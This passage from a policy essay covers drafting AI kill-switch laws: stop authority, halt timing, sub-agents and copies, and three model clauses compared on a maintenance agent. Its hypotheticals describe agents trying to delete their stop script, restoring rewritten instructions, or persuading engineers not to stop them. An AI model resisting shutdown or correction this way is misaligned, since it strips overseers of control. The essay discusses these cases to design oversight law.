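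A system may have no stop because nobody has the legal authority to order one, as well as because it lacks the equipment. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. That figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because a system halted before it does harm is less likely to appear in a database of harmful incidents. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked a person with clear authority to order it, and physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. A law on deepfakes may therefore need to give someone the power to order a stop, while a law on agents needs to require a working control.

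Permission to use a control doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. A clause on agents should name someone who is required to act on an alert, as well as the people who are permitted to.

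### How fast, and how far

Perez compares a legal time limit with the braking of a train. No rule can shorten the distance a train physically needs to stop, but a speed limit can make that distance safe. Limiting how fast an agent acts works the same way. If an agent makes *r* irreversible changes per second and takes *t* seconds to stop, it can make up to *r* × *t* more changes after the order to stop. If a regulator tolerates five, the program around the model must limit an agent with a 35-second stop to one irreversible change every seven seconds, and an agent with a 60-second stop to one every twelve. The law can set the number of changes allowed after the order and let each company choose between a faster stop and a slower agent.

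An immediate halt can cause harm. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave customers' bookings split between two systems. The clause should allow enough time to reach a safe state, with a fixed maximum so that "making it safe" doesn't become a reason to carry on. It should also prevent the agent from restarting by itself. None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

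How much a stop shuts down depends on what "the system" includes. Weitzel doubts that courts can draw a clear line between programs that work together seamlessly, and recommends that regulators specify which connections matter. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says it's often unclear what counts as shutting an agent down, and proposes that the law identify the agent with a legal entity, an "A-corp", which holds property and faces sanctions. Legal records would then show whether that entity still exists, although the paper concedes that this doesn't completely define shutdown. Dissolving an A-corp doesn't end a process on a server, so an engineer would still need a list of the processes, sub-agents and queued jobs to stop.

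Copies are harder to cover. A law can reasonably make an operator responsible for every copy in its own accounts, and at least for finding and reporting any copy that its agent made elsewhere. Released weights are different because strangers have downloaded them, and nobody can switch off all those computers. A duty to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban the release of weights. Some people favour a ban because release permanently gives up the power to stop a model. Others think open models are worth the risk, partly because outsiders can study them. A legislature should decide this openly rather than leave a court to infer a ban from a requirement to stop "all" copies.

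### Who updates the terms

Laws often contain assumptions about business that stop being true. The EU's Digital Services Act assumes that one user of a platform provides a piece of content and another requests it. Platforms now offer AI tools that help write posts, and Reed and colleagues cite an argument that content a user and a platform's tool produce together falls outside the Act.

A regulator can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. But a definition determines who has legal duties, and there is a good case for leaving that to elected legislators. Weitzel doubts that even a regulator with full powers could keep up, noting that training costs fell by more than 90% in the year to January 2025. Such a fall would quickly make a threshold based on training cost outdated, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

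The drafter can reduce the problem by separating out the terms that are likely to become outdated. "Every sub-agent has ended" will mean much the same in ten years, whereas "within 60 seconds" may soon look slow. The statute could define a complete stop and let the regulator set the time limit and the test method. It could also set a maximum time limit that the regulator can't exceed, so that lobbying can't gradually remove the requirement.

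### One clause in three drafts

These illustrative drafts rewrite the invented registration clause. A real bill would also need penalties, exemptions and definitions of several of the drafts' terms.

**Draft A** puts the property in the scope definition.

> An autonomous system is software that can act on other computers without a person's approval and that its operator cannot stop. The operator of an autonomous system must register it.

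**Draft B** keeps the broad definition and adds a duty.

> An autonomous system is software that can act on other computers without a person's approval. Its operator must be able at any time to bring it to a safe halt within 60 seconds. The halt is complete when none of the system's processes or sub-agents is running in an account the operator controls, and no job the system queued is waiting anywhere. The system must not restart until a person the operator has named allows it. The operator must test the halt every six months while the system is in operation.

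**Draft C** consists of draft B and a trigger.

> The operator must log the system's actions. The operator must report any action by the system that weakened an authorised person's power to stop or change the system, or would have done so if successful, whatever the reason for the action. The operator must make the report within 72 hours of discovering the action.

The results below compare two versions of the maintenance agent in each pair. In the last three pairs, both versions have a complete stop.

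| Pair | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control: a stop command exists, or none does | Covers only the agent without one | Covers both; only the company with a stop command complies | As draft B |
| Reach: the stop cancels the 3 a.m. job, or leaves it | Covers neither, or only the agent whose job goes ahead, depending on what "stop" means | Covers both; only the company whose stop cancels the job complies | As draft B |
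| Compliance: the agent accepts the stop, or tries to delete the stop script and fails | Covers neither | Covers both; the company complies in both cases | Covers both; the company must report only the attempted deletion |
| Task: replace a certificate, or keep the service healthy | Covers neither | Covers both, with the same duties | As draft B |
| Tools: the agent runs commands, or only writes a report | Covers neither | Covers only the agent that runs commands | As draft B |
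| **Pairs treated differently** | **1, or 2 on the wider reading** | **3** | **4** |

The original clause treated only the tools pair differently. Draft A's definition tracks the stop control, but the draft only requires a company that can't stop its agent to fill in a form. The company can avoid even that by adding a nominal stop button.

Draft B's definition tracks only tool use, as the original did, and its duty covers stop control and reach. Under that duty, if the company's cloud provider doesn't let customers cancel queued jobs, the company has to switch providers or prevent the agent from queuing jobs. Draft B still permits an agent that attacks its stop script every night, as long as the attacks fail.

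Draft C would bring those attacks to the regulator's attention. It also covers an agent that restores its old instructions after the company has rewritten them, because it refers to the power to change the system as well as the power to stop it. It will produce some false alarms. If the agent replaces an expired password and accidentally locks out the engineer, the company has to report it, even though the agent wasn't resisting anyone. These false alarms seem acceptable in exchange for not having to prove a motive, since the engineer is locked out either way.

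Draft C would still not cover an agent that avoids a stop by persuading the engineer. The agent might say that stopping now will corrupt the booking records. This may be useful advice or a way to keep running, but the agent has not weakened the engineer's power to stop it in either case. The drafter could add false statements to the trigger, and an investigator could then compare what the agent told the engineer with the state of the database. The definition would still not cover an agent that gives a true but selective warning, or one that would resist a stop but has never had occasion to. A copy on a stranger's server could also keep running after the operator had completed the halt.

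None of the drafts treats open-ended tasks differently. A legislature could require monthly tests for agents whose work has no end point, but a vendor might avoid them by giving every agent an end date a year away. Basing the frequency of testing on what the agent can damage would be safer.

### Signs that a definition has gone wrong

A reader can find many of these faults without technical knowledge, by imagining how a company would respond to the text:

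- The company can leave the law by adding a stop button that nobody has to test.
- An agent that the law covers on Monday falls outside it on Tuesday because it has stopped following instructions.
- A company that looks for faults takes on duties that a company that doesn't look can avoid.
- The operator has to know why the agent acted before it can tell whether to report the action.
- The law requires people to be able to stop "the system" but doesn't specify whether that includes sub-agents, copies and queued jobs.
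- The company can't tell whether the law applies without information that only its supplier has.
- A person's approval before the agent starts counts as proof that someone can stop it afterwards.
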